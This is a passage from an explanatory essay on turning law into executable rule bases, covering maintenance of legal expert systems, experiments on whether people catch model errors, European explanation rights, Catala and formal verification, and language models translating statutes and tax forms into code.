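Language models raise the same concern, since they can produce fluent legal reasons for almost any conclusion. In two experiments by Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, 2024), lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. In a third, participants told the two apart more often than chance would predict. Willingness to act on advice does not measure whether people can recognise bad advice.

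Citron argues that the hearing officers who decide appeals tend to presume that computers don't make mistakes, which makes wrong outcomes more likely. If so, a trace could hurt the claimant by giving the officer an orderly list of reasons for a decision the officer already trusts. Not all reviewers defer in this way. Terry Carney, an Australian tribunal member, ruled against Robodebt's averaging even though a program had calculated the debts. But he had a legal question to decide, and a hearing officer who has to find a fault in the code is in a much weaker position.

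Mistakes can also arise from the interaction between the program and its user, outside the program's rules and reasoning. De Bruin and colleagues drew on earlier studies to identify five possible causes of wrong decisions in this interaction, then used the list to look for risks in a system that a Dutch municipality used for income support claims. This was a small case study meant to illustrate the method, so it doesn't establish how common such mistakes are. In one example, an official using MR-ABW probably answered a question wrongly and so denied a parent an earnings allowance, an error that an audit of the rule base alone would have missed.

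A slip like that can do more damage in a rule-based system than in a statistical one. In *Striking the Balance*, a study of Swedish social security, Enqvist (2023) explains that one wrong value may affect a statistical model less, whereas fixed rules apply directly to whatever data they receive.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The most careful test of whether seeing inside a model helps people notice its mistakes involved apartment prices rather than law. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a formula that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or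 eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception described below.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version.

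The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed $1,050,000 and the predicted price was much too high. People who saw the formula could have spotted this, but on average they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not see it.

The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both versions of the model overestimated its price, by different amounts. People who saw the formula estimated the price less accurately, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's predictions. The evidence about catching mistakes therefore depends a good deal on one imaginary apartment.

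The later experiments tested possible explanations.

| Experiment | People recruited | What changed | Correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse with the formula visible |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to typical US prices | Worse with the formula visible |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | People who saw the formula did better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
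| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a note that an apartment was unusual | Worse with the formula visible, but almost no difference with the note |

The researchers suspect information overload. People busy with the formula may not have noticed the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage nearly vanished when a note pointed out the combination.

The participants were online workers, who received a flat $2.50 in the first two experiments. An official deciding a claim would have more training and more at stake. A price formula also differs from a set of legal rules. But the mistake resembles the one about the amputee with "no foot problems", because in both a rule that worked for ordinary cases failed on a combination its designers had not considered. The experiments also show that a person can understand a model well enough to predict its answers and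 still be bad at noticing when those answers are wrong.

Research is mixed on whether people lose trust in a program that errs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last in their first experiment because earlier work had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. Dijkstra's later result suggests otherwise, perhaps because the tasks differed.

### When explanations do help

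In one experiment, explainable suggestions combined with experience appeared to help people reject wrong suggestions. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, gave participants asylum and residence permit cases based on the work of the Dutch immigration service. Participants decided the cases unaided, with suggestions from explicit rules, or with suggestions from a machine learning system, and some suggestions were wrong. Both kinds of support led to more correct decisions overall, but even experienced participants missed some of the wrong suggestions.

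This task is closer to what officials do than guessing apartment prices is, but the study can't isolate the effect of readable rules, because only the machine learning system gave a level of certainty with each suggestion. The researchers used only cases whose outcome was not contested, so that there would be a correct answer. We can therefore learn little from the results about cases in which experts disagree about the law.

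The apartment experiments suggest two ways to improve a review. The first is to have officials record their own decision before they see the program's. This takes nearly as long as deciding without the program, so it makes more sense for a sample of cases than for all of them. The second is to flag unusual cases. Enqvist reports that the automated systems of Sweden's Social Insurance Agency can interrupt a case when data is missing or has a low reliability score, even though about 99% of decisions on the national dental subsidy are fully automatic. These interruptions catch only problems that somebody anticipated, so they would probably miss the pensioner with two homes.

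Clancey's later idea for teaching with MYCIN would address this weakness. He would have challenged medical students to bring new cases from the clinic that the program got wrong and to explain why it failed. Benefits lawyers could do the same with a rule base and their clients' files. They would read each trace expecting to find a mistake, and they would often already have a view of the right answer.

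### The right to an explanation in European law

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what people can demand when a company or public body makes an automated decision about them. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide it, but what the company now had to do was still unsettled.

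According to the Swiss legal site CDBF, the Vienna court that referred the case, C-203/22, thought she should receive at least the data, the mathematical formula and the values the company had assigned. The CJEU instead required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The explanation must enable the person to understand which of their data the decision used and how, and to challenge the decision. Disclosing an algorithm does not meet this requirement, because it is not concise or intelligible enough. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, adds that a complex formula or a detailed list of steps would fail for the same reason. A full printout of every rule that fired could therefore be inadequate, though a short trace in plain language might well be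 acceptable.

A company can't avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Rule-based systems suit this well because one can change a fact and rerun the rules. The claimant whose employer entered a monthly wage in the weekly field could receive a letter saying "we recorded weekly earnings of 600, and you would qualify with less than 200". She would spot the mistake faster there than in a full trace.

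This kind of explanation is less useful when the rule is wrong. Carla, in the Robodebt example, could have learned that she would owe nothing if her employer had reported lower earnings for the year. This would have been true but given her no reason to think the debt was unlawful. A description of the procedure the agency used would have shown her that it divided her annual pay by 26. She could have taken that to a lawyer who knew that the law counts earnings fortnight by fortnight.

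## What happens when the law changes and the rule base grows?

When someone finds a faulty rule or a legislature amends the law, a programmer has to update the rule base without breaking the other rules. Sergot and colleagues expected readable rules to make this easy. In Prolog, they wrote, "individual statements can be understood independently of one another", whereas in many programming languages the effect of a line can depend on what earlier lines have done.

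A reader can understand a rule on its own, but needs the other rules to work out its consequences. For example, Rule 2 of the toy benefit system excludes full-time students. To work out who loses the benefit because of it, a reader would need to find every other rule about who is a full-time student.

### Two amendments to the toy benefit

Suppose Parliament gives full-time students a free travel pass. Two years later it extends the pass to apprentices by providing that an apprentice counts as a full-time student for the purposes of the pass. The programmer adds a rule each time.

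```
Rule 4   X is entitled to a travel pass
           if X is a full-time student

Rule 5   X is a full-time student
           if X is an apprentice
```

Dev is a resident apprentice who earns 150 a week.

| | Travel pass | Weekly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| After Rule 4 | No | Yes |
| After Rule 5 | Yes | No |
| What the law now provides | Yes | Yes |

Rule 5 gives apprentices their passes, so any test of the travel pass will succeed. But Rule 2 uses the same term, and Dev loses his benefit because of an amendment that was supposed to help him. Rules 1 to 3 haven't changed, and a lawyer who compared them with the benefit law again would find that they still match. A careful reader of Rule 5 might notice that "for the purposes of the pass" is missing, but would have to know about Rule 2 to see that the omission matters, which is much harder with five hundred rules than with five.

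The programmer could avoid this by never sharing terms between laws, but would then have to find and update every copy of a term when its definition changed. Routen and Bench-Capon discuss a British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. Another section sets pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. In August 1978, an expert might have said that "men over 95 and women over 90" qualified, which would have been wrong within a year. A rule based on dates of birth would last longer, but it would still depend on the ages 65 and 60 without stating them. If Parliament changed those ages, nothing in the rule would show that it needed updating.

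If the rules shared one definition, the new ages would apply to the pension rule automatically. That would be correct if Parliament meant the change to cover that pension, and a mistake like the one about Dev if it didn't. So a programmer who chooses between sharing a definition and copying it is deciding how far the definition extends, which is a legal question.

Exceptions and cross-references spread a rule's meaning over several places. Under the UK's Housing Act 1985, a tenancy is secure if the landlord and the tenant each meet a condition, but the next subsection makes this subject to a schedule and to parts of four other sections. Someone encoding the Act can gather all the exceptions into one rule, but that rule matches no single provision and needs checking whenever any of the provisions it draws on changes. If they keep the general rule short instead, a reader can easily compare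 it with its subsection but can't tell from that rule alone whether a tenancy is secure.

The order of the rules can matter too. Bench-Capon and Gordon point out in *Isomorphism and Argumentation* that Prolog tries rules in the order they appear, so an earlier rule can hide a later one that conflicts with it. An amendment might then change a result if the programmer inserts it at the top of the file, but not if they insert it at the bottom.

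Sergot and colleagues met these difficulties in the citizenship program. They could restructure it fairly simply while it was small. Once it had hundreds of rules, the ease of making a change was "largely a matter of luck", and usually depended on whether they had happened to choose a convenient term at the start. One page later, they list ease of modification among the advantages of the approach. They saw no alternative to trial and error, at least for existing legislation, and were developing special editors and data dictionaries to help with it.

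### Isomorphism

Around 1990, researchers proposed giving the rule base the same structure as the legal text, which they called isomorphism. *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) requires every item in the rule base to come from a single self-contained unit of the source, though one unit may produce several rules. The pension rule with dates of birth breaks this requirement because it combines the section on the pension with the one on pensionable age. When a section changes, the programmer follows a link to the rules that came from it, replaces them and, in theory, can leave everything else alone.

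Bench-Capon and Coenen tried this on compensation claims by employees with work-related injuries against British Coal, the state-owned mining company. Their 1992 paper, *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, lists the changes such a system would have to incorporate in a typical year.

| Source of change | Changes a year |
|---|---|
| Court judgments in British Coal cases | 10–20 |
| Relevant judgments about other employers | 5 |
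| New regulations | Up to 20 |
| Technical instructions | 10 |
| British Coal's own policy decisions | 10–15 |
| Other changes, such as new medical opinion | 30 |

The total could reach 100 changes a year, or about two a week, at unpredictable times. Many would be minor, but a rule base that nobody updated would soon be wrong.

Three developers, two of whom had never built a legal system, produced a pilot in six person-months. The project also designed tools to show what an amendment might affect. One tool puts a warning triangle on each rule that came from a changed passage, and it was also meant to flag rules that depend on an altered rule. That feature would probably have flagged Rule 2 when the programmer added Rule 5.

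Another tool looked for inconsistencies, including some that are not strict contradictions. For example, a rule base might contain both "every apprentice is a full-time student" and "no apprentice is a full-time student". Both rules could be true if there were no apprentices, but there are, so at least one must be wrong. The tool could find only some of these problems, and Bench-Capon and Coenen thought that finding all of them might take an impractical amount of computation. Some of the project's other tools existed only as rough specifications, and they were not meant to handle a reform that replaced the law entirely.

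Isomorphism takes extra work and can make a program slower. Sergot also objected that many statutes are a mess after years of amendments, so a rule base that copies their structure will be a mess too. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that Parliament will keep amending the messy text, so anyone who tidies up the rules will have to reinterpret the text after each amendment. The lawyers who check the rules also know the statute's structure and not the programmer's. These are good reasons to keep an awkward structure in a system that has to last for years, but weaker ones for a small, short-lived program.

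Their own example suggests the discipline is hard to keep. Section 86 of the Mines and Quarries Act 1954 requires safe buildings on the surface of a mine, and section 87 requires safe access to places where people work. The rule labelled "Section86" determines whether a manager complies with the Act, and one of its conditions concerns the workplace requirements in section 87. If Parliament added another duty, the programmer would have to change that rule even though section 86 stayed the same.

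Rule bases can match a statute section by section and still behave differently. Bench-Capon and Gordon encoded a few sections of German family law in three such isomorphic ways. The law obliges people to support their parents, children and other relatives in direct line, with exceptions. One exception, whose section number suggests it was a later amendment, covers relatives who became needy through their own immoral behaviour. An encoder can write it as an argument against the duty, which somebody then has to weigh against the general rule, or as a rule that stops the general rule from applying. Both encodings are isomorphic, but they produce different explanations and suit different administrative procedures. Whoever adds an amendment still has to decide how it relates to the existing law.

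There is fairly little evidence that isomorphism makes maintenance easier. Bench-Capon and Coenen acknowledged that one case could not prove it, and neither of their papers compares how long amendments took with and without isomorphism. Bench-Capon and Gordon later described the benefits as "clear and proven" but cited no such comparison. They mention that SoftLaw, the company behind the large Australian systems, based its method on a similar idea. SoftLaw's experience is reasonable evidence that people can apply the idea on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much work the idea saves.

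### Half the rules in a year

Rule bases outside the law were hard to maintain too. XCON, originally called R1, checked orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical machine fitted together. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that DEC's manufacturing organisation had used it regularly since January 1980.

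Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language called RIME.

XCON's rules didn't depend on vague statutes or court rulings, and DEC's own products determined what a correct configuration was. Legal interpretation therefore can't be the whole reason large rule bases are hard to maintain. Their size and the pace of change would cause problems even if everyone agreed on what the rules should be.

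### A year spent finding out what the rules did

The French tax administration calculates income tax with rules in its own language, M, which dates from 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) reports that by 2018 the system had 92,000 lines of M in 48 files, and officials were updating it every year to follow the law.

In the 1990s the administration wanted to run the calculation twice with slightly different inputs, so that taxpayers could see the effect of a reform. It lacked the expertise to extend M, so it wrote the new part in C, a conventional programming language, and this part grew to 35,000 lines. The administration later published most of the M rules but withheld the C code because it feared that attackers could exploit security flaws. Without the C code, outsiders could not reproduce a tax bill from the published rules.

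The published rules were also harder to understand than they looked. Merigoux and colleagues give a simplified example, a tax break that can be larger for households with at least three children. Put into near-English, the rule is:

```
if (number of children + 0) is more than 2
   the tax break is 20% of the tax owed,
      or the minimum break if that is larger
otherwise
   the tax break is the minimum break
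```

The "+ 0" handles boxes that taxpayers leave blank on the form. M gives a blank box a special value, "undefined". Without the "+ 0", comparing "undefined" with 2 gives "undefined", so the whole "if" is undefined too and the household gets neither amount. Adding 0 turns the blank into an ordinary 0, and the household gets the minimum. A programmer who removed the "+ 0" because it looked pointless would take the tax break from everyone who had left the box blank. M also has its own way of rounding, which turns 2.49996 into 3.

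Merigoux and colleagues took more than a year to work out such conventions. They entered invented households into the administration's online tax calculator and adjusted their account of M until it gave the same answers. Eventually the administration let them read the source code of its compiler, the program that translates M into a form a computer can run. They were not allowed to take any information away. They then wrote a new compiler, Mlang, and a small companion language to replace the C code.

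Mlang matched the old system on every available test, including 476 usable cases from the administration's own collection. This is good evidence that Mlang does what the old system did, but much weaker evidence that either applies the tax code correctly, because Mlang would reproduce any mistake in the M rules. The tests provide some check against the law, since lawyers write them by hand, but they cover a limited variety of households. Many also date from earlier years and describe situations that the current rules would reject, so the tests, like the rules, need maintenance.

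By 2020 the administration had approved the move to Mlang. The French government's catalogue of public code now lists a copy of Mlang under the administration's own account (data.code.gouv.fr, *Mlang*). Merigoux has also helped develop Catala, a newer language for encoding statutes.

### What Colorado pays

Colorado's benefits system, which made many wrong decisions after its launch in 2004, is still in use. According to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System*, the state has paid Deloitte 30 to 50 million dollars a year since 2018 to maintain and update the system. These payments cover improvements as well as updates for changes in the law, so they overstate the cost of keeping the rules current.

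Even so, the work has fallen behind. In 2024 a state agency reported a backlog of 57 projects, which Deloitte estimated would take 175,500 to 250,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is roughly 90 to 125 years of work for one person. In one case, a county worker found a fault that kept a woman with a high-risk pregnancy from getting benefits, and Deloitte took at least two months to correct it.

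In 2025 the federal law H.R. 1 changed who qualifies for food stamps and Medicaid. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) puts the cost of updating Colorado's system for this one law at about 60 million dollars. Independent assessments found that the system's parts were so interdependent that even small changes were risky and expensive. State officials had believed that the system was modular, meaning that programmers could change one part without affecting the others.

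Colorado decided to build a new system, at an early estimate of 140 to 190 million dollars over three to four years. Adapting the old one to H.R. 1 would therefore cost at least 30% as much as replacing it. The Georgetown account relies on interviews with senior Colorado officials, who had an interest in justifying the decision.

### Cases nobody foresaw

A rule base can also go wrong because the world has changed, even if nobody has amended anything. A system is brittle if it gives a confident answer to a case its builders did not foresee. This differs from an error in a case they did foresee, such as when the programmer typed "at most 200" instead of "less than 200". The encoders already knew what should happen to a claimant on exactly 200, so a test could have exposed the mistake.

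Suppose a delivery app opens in the country with the toy benefit. Ines receives 300 a week from the app and spends 150 hiring a van. The form asks for her weekly earnings, she enters 300, and the program refuses her. The people who wrote the law and the rules were thinking of wages, so they had no view on whether to deduct the van. No test would have included a case like hers, and there was no agreed answer to test against. Her trace looks as certain as Anna's. An official might have refused her too, but could also have noticed the case was unusual and asked for advice.

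Negation as failure can make a system more brittle, because when a new situation calls for a rule nobody has written, the engine treats the missing rule as a reason to answer no.

Builders can guard against some of this. The French system stops with an error if a taxpayer ticks both "single" and "married". Merigoux and colleagues also used a program that searches for unusual inputs. It produced about 30,000 valid households, which they reduced to 275. These covered parts of the calculation that the administration's tests had missed, and lawyers could examine the cases before a real household of that kind appeared. But the search can only combine answers to questions already on the form, and Ines's form has no question about a van.

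### Do rule bases age worse than other records of the law?

Defenders of rule bases can reply that conventional software and paper manuals also go out of date. British Coal's claims staff had to keep up with the same changes every year without a program. Bench-Capon and Coenen note that governments have to announce changes to tax law well in advance because companies need time to alter their payroll software.

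Bench-Capon and Coenen thought that legal rule bases were harder to maintain than conventional programs. A payroll program mainly holds rates and thresholds, which change at regular intervals, while a legal rule base also holds interpretations, which a court can overturn at any time. But this compares programs that do different jobs. A conventional program containing the same interpretations would need the same changes, and programmers would have to find where to make them in code that might not resemble the statute.

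The French system allows a more direct comparison, because the same administration maintained M rules and C code for the same tax for about 25 years. The C code fared worse, since Merigoux and colleagues had to design a language to replace it but could keep the 92,000 lines of rules and run them on a new compiler. This supports Sergot and colleagues' advice to keep the rules separate from the program that applies them, though it is only one case, and the C code was written for a more awkward task. Overall, rule bases probably don't age faster than conventional programs that do the same work, but the evidence only weakly supports the original claim that they are easy to modify.

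A program applies a mistaken rule more consistently than officials with a manual would. If a manual for benefits staff wrongly treated apprentices as students, some officials would follow it, while others would remember the old practice or ask a colleague. The program applies Rule 5 to every apprentice from the day the programmer installs the rule. Correcting the rule is just as quick, but first somebody has to notice that apprentices have stopped receiving the benefit.

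## Can formal proof and language models close the gap between law and code?

Denis Merigoux worked out the conventions of M, the French tax administration's programming language, and then helped design Catala, a language for law whose conventions anyone can look up because its designers defined them mathematically. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe it in *Catala*. The language is one of the tools of Rules as Code, a movement that since about 2018 has urged governments to publish law, or even draft it, in a form that computers can run. Another is OpenFisca, an open-source project that encodes French tax and benefit rules in ordinary Python.

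### One rule and one exception

Catala uses default logic, a formal logic for rules that hold unless an exception applies. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had argued that this logic best fits the structure of statutes, as James Grimmelmann explains in a review for Jotwell.

Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home leave some of the gain out of their taxable income. The limit is $250,000, or $500,000 for certain couples who file a joint return. Put into near-English, the Catala version looks like this:

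```
Section 121(b)(1): the excluded gain may not exceed $250,000

      the cap equals $250,000

Section 121(b)(2)(A): for some joint returns, read $500,000
                      in place of $250,000

      exception
      the cap equals $500,000
        if paragraph A applies
```

A real Catala file contains the statute's own words where this example has paraphrases, so each piece of code sits directly under the text it encodes. Under another rule, paragraph A applies when the couple files jointly, at least one of them has owned the home for long enough, both have lived there for long enough, and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years.

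Suppose a couple make a gain of $400,000. If paragraph A applies, the cap is $500,000 and they owe no tax on the gain. If one of them never lived in the house, paragraph A does not apply, so the cap stays at $250,000 and $150,000 is taxable.

Merigoux and colleagues write the general form as

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :− c⟩

Here c is the general result, j is the condition for it, and each e is an exception. In the example, c is $250,000, j is always true, and there is one exception. The result depends on how many exceptions apply.

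| Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | The value given by that exception |
| Two or more | The program stops and reports a conflict |
| None, and j is true | c |
| None, and j is false | No value |

If the programmer left out the word "exception", the program would hold two definitions of the cap with nothing to rank them. For a couple who satisfy paragraph A, the program would stop with an error instead of applying one of them. This is safer than the outcome Kowalski described, in which an engine could derive that a student both was and was not entitled to a benefit. But the error appears only when somebody runs a case in which both definitions hold, and if the encoders forgot the whole exception, there is no conflict to trigger it.

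### Lawyers and programmers at one screen

Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at a large French administration. The lawyers wrote a detailed specification in ordinary French, and the programmers turned it into code, often without looking at the statute. The specification was frequently ambiguous, so the programmers spent hours on the phone to the lawyers. Merigoux and colleagues recommend pair programming instead, in which a lawyer and a programmer work through the text together and agree on each piece of code. They don't expect lawyers to write Catala themselves.

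The work is slow. In four two-hour sessions, the pairs encoded about 15% of Section 121, which a lawyer on the project considered one of the hardest sections in the tax code. Working in pairs and placing code beside the statute help people translate the law faithfully and let others check the translation later, but, as Grimmelmann points out, neither practice changes what the program does.

In a small study, Merigoux and colleagues tested whether law students could check code against the law. They showed part of the Section 121 code to 18 French students with no programming experience, after reversing one comparison so that "at most" became "at least" or the other way round. After a short introduction and 15 minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Only two of the seven had spotted the reversed comparison, so five were ready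 to vouch for code with a serious mistake in it. Merigoux and colleagues still find the result very encouraging after a two-hour course. Students who knew US tax law might have done better.

Encoding French family benefits in Catala produced a more useful result. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and from executive orders, and the Catala version runs to about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. Merigoux and colleagues compared its answers with those of the state's online simulator and found no differences. They then read the simulator's source code, which is part of OpenFisca, and found that it had missed a rule for France's overseas territories, where an income cap does not apply to families with one child. The OpenFisca project corrected the mistake.

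So the test cases had missed an error that people found by reading and comparing two encodings. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) places the error in the production software of the agency that pays the benefits. The Catala paper says it was in the simulator's code, so it isn't evidence that any family received the wrong amount.

### What a proof covers

Catala's compiler translates each program into a conventional programming language in several steps. The most delicate step replaces defaults and exceptions with constructs that ordinary languages have. Merigoux and colleagues proved this step correct using F*, a proof assistant (a program that checks every line of a mathematical proof). The proof is 3,500 lines long and took one person about a month. The work was worthwhile because they discovered that their original theorem was false and had to find a weaker one that held.

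According to the theorem, if a default expression has a certain value, its translation has the corresponding value. This covers only part of the third of the four checks, whether the engine runs the code correctly, because the proof leaves out some features of the language. The compiler people use is also separate software, and its designers compared about 100 lines of it with the proved version by eye. Even a correct compiler would carry over an encoder's mistake, such as typing $50,000 for $500,000.

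Other proofs can help with the second check, whether the code matches the encoders' reading of the law. Someone states a property the code should have, such as that nobody owes a negative amount of tax. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for a possible taxpayer for whom the property fails. If it finds one, the programmer has an example of the fault, and if it proves that none can exist, the property holds for every input.

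| Check | What a proof can establish | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| The encoders read the law correctly | Nothing | The whole question |
| The code matches their reading | That the code has a stated property, or always gives the same answers as another encoding | Stating the right properties, or trusting the other encoding |
| The engine runs the code correctly | That translation preserves the program's meaning | Any steps and features outside the proof |
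| The facts are right | Nothing | The whole question |

Heydari and Leowald want to extend this approach to programs written by a language model. In their design, a small checker called the kernel works independently of the model and would reject programs that mix up kinds of object, leave some inputs without an answer, produce conflicts or violate stated constraints. A small checker is easier to trust because people can examine all of it, which nobody can do with a large language model. Heydari and Leowald promise "provable correctness" for matters such as deadlines and tax, but they define it as certainty that the result follows from the encoded rules. They accept that the rules may be wrong and call this the specification gap.

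### One month after 31 January

Even simple date calculations can contain a legal choice. There is no 31 February, so a period of one month that starts on 31 January could end on the last day of February or run into March. Under German law, it ends on the last day of February. Where the law doesn't specify a rule, a programmer who calls a standard date function accepts the choice built into it, probably without noticing.

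Rounding to the end of the month also breaks a familiar rule of arithmetic. In a year that isn't a leap year,

- 31 January plus one month is 28 February, and another month makes 28 March
- 31 January plus two months is 31 March

A person with a one-month deadline and a one-month extension could therefore lose three days compared with someone who had two months from the start. Heydari and Leowald build on work by Raphaël Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux, who in 2024 formalised date arithmetic for law with an explicit direction of rounding. Their method also detects ambiguous date calculations without running the program. Encoders can then see that they have a choice to make, but they still need a statute or a court to settle which date is right.

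The first version of Catala avoided part of the problem by measuring all durations in days. Section 121 requires two years of ownership, and a regulation defines a year as 365 days for this purpose, so the encoders wrote 730 days. Without such a regulation, somebody would have to decide whether a leap day counts.

Researchers have also automated the search for test cases. CUTECat, a tool for Catala that Pierre Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat presented in 2025, uses concolic execution. It runs the program on one case, records each condition that affected the route through the code, and uses a solver to find a case that would take a different route. Heydari and Leowald report that it can generate hundreds of thousands of cases, reaching combinations of exceptions that a reviewer would overlook.

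These cases come without correct answers, so somebody still has to work out what the law requires in each. They also follow the boundaries in the code, which may differ from those in the law. Suppose the programmer of the toy benefit typed "at most 200" where the law requires "under 200". To test the other side of that condition, a solver might return a claimant who earns 201. The program correctly refuses this claimant, and nobody tests one who earns exactly 200, whom the program would wrongly accept.

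### Language models as encoders

In autoformalization, a language model translates ordinary text into formal rules. This could remove much of the work of encoding law, which was considerable even for a few sections in Witt and colleagues' copyright experiment. Success rates reported in 2025 and 2026 range from about 50% to 100%, partly because researchers have counted very different things as success.

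In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) used a language model to translate the data breach laws of 13 US states into Python. The programs passed 89.4% of the tests, each of which checked whether the model had correctly recorded one feature of a provision, such as whether it imposes an obligation or what conditions it contains. But the programs store the conditions as English phrases, so they can't determine whether a particular company has to notify its customers.

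In another result from 2025, 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law was syntactically valid. Heydari and Leowald cite this as evidence that autoformalization is feasible. But syntactic validity only means that the code follows the grammar of the programming language, so a valid program can still calculate every taxpayer's bill incorrectly.

Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, used a more demanding test. The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit for activities such as building a wind turbine. Officials wrote a decision model for each activity. Graus asked GPT-5.1 to write 95 of these models from the legal text, then ran the generated and official versions of 58 of them on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. Even when the prompt listed the official model's inputs and outputs, the two versions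 agreed on only 51–53% of cases, averaged over the models.

For models with a yes-or-no answer, agreement was about 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 did much better on some attempts than on others, although the attempts differed only in the worked example included in the prompt. When only the best of five attempts at each activity was counted, a third of the generated models agreed with the official one in every case, so GPT-5.1 could often do the task but didn't do it reliably.

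A program's structure was a poor guide to its answers. One generated program for wind turbine noise closely resembled the official one but gave the same answer in only 30% of cases. Another, for alarm systems, matched every official answer with two decision steps, although the official one had nine. Many of the official steps only passed a value along. Reviewers who judge generated rules by their resemblance to a familiar encoding could therefore approve the first program and reject the second.

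### Checking an answer three times

Amazon sells a service that uses autoformalization to check what chatbots tell customers about a company's policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A language model first turns the policy document into logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the answer into logic, and a solver compares the translations. The service approves the answer only if the translations agree and the answer follows from the rules.

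The paper's best-known figure is a soundness above 99%. In Amazon's version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

On a benchmark of questions about policy documents, the service made 1,689 decisions, of which 10 were wrong approvals, giving a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong, and it approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards caution and is incomplete on its own. They consider this caution worthwhile in regulated industries because an unapproved answer can go to a person, while a wrong approval can mislead a customer.

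All three translations of the chatbot's answer are checked against a single encoding of the policy, so their agreement is no evidence that the encoding is correct. A case study of Ryanair's refund policy shows how an encoding can be wrong. The policy first says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later makes exceptions, for instance for people the airline refused to let board. The language model encoded the first statement as a rule without exceptions. The service then found that the rules contradicted each other about passengers who were refused boarding, which led the reviewers to the error.

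After several hours of human correction, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 tests, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The reviewers had used some of those tests while making their corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. They also found ambiguities in the policy that a better translation could not remove. For example, a refund may be available after a five-hour delay, but it isn't clear whether someone who took the delayed flight qualifies.

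### A hundred percent of the tax returns

The best result so far concerns US income tax. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models encode 26 federal and state tax forms in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, with a separate function for each box that requires a calculation. The system ran the functions on example returns and compared every box with the answer from OpenTaxSolver, a tax program written by people. Where a box differed, the language model rewrote its function, and the system repeated the comparison. Han and colleagues then tested the finished programs on accountant-prepared returns that the system had not used during development.

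With GPT-6, the finished program got every box right on all 51 of these returns. The abstract contrasts this with 66% for the most advanced language model alone. The full results for GPT-6 suggest a somewhat different explanation for the improvement.

| How GPT-6 produced the returns | Fully correct, tax year 2025 | Fully correct, tax year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated each return directly | 38% | – |
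| Calculated directly, with web search | 66% | – |
| Wrote a program in one attempt | 95% | 100% |
| Wrote a program, then checked and repaired it | 100% | 100% |

Most of the gain came from having GPT-6 write a program instead of doing the calculations itself. Checking and repair added five percentage points in one year and nothing in the other. Based on the 2025 percentages, Han and colleagues appear to have scored the programs on 40 returns and the direct calculations on 50, so the comparison with 66% may not use the same returns.

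Repair helped weaker models more, though not consistently. It raised GPT-5.5's score from 17.5% to 95% for 2025 but only from 29.4% to 35.3% for 2024, where a single faulty box made every return with a refund wrong. With Claude Opus 5.5, the ordinary method, in which the model debugs its whole program, did better than the box-by-box method for 2025 but worse for 2024.

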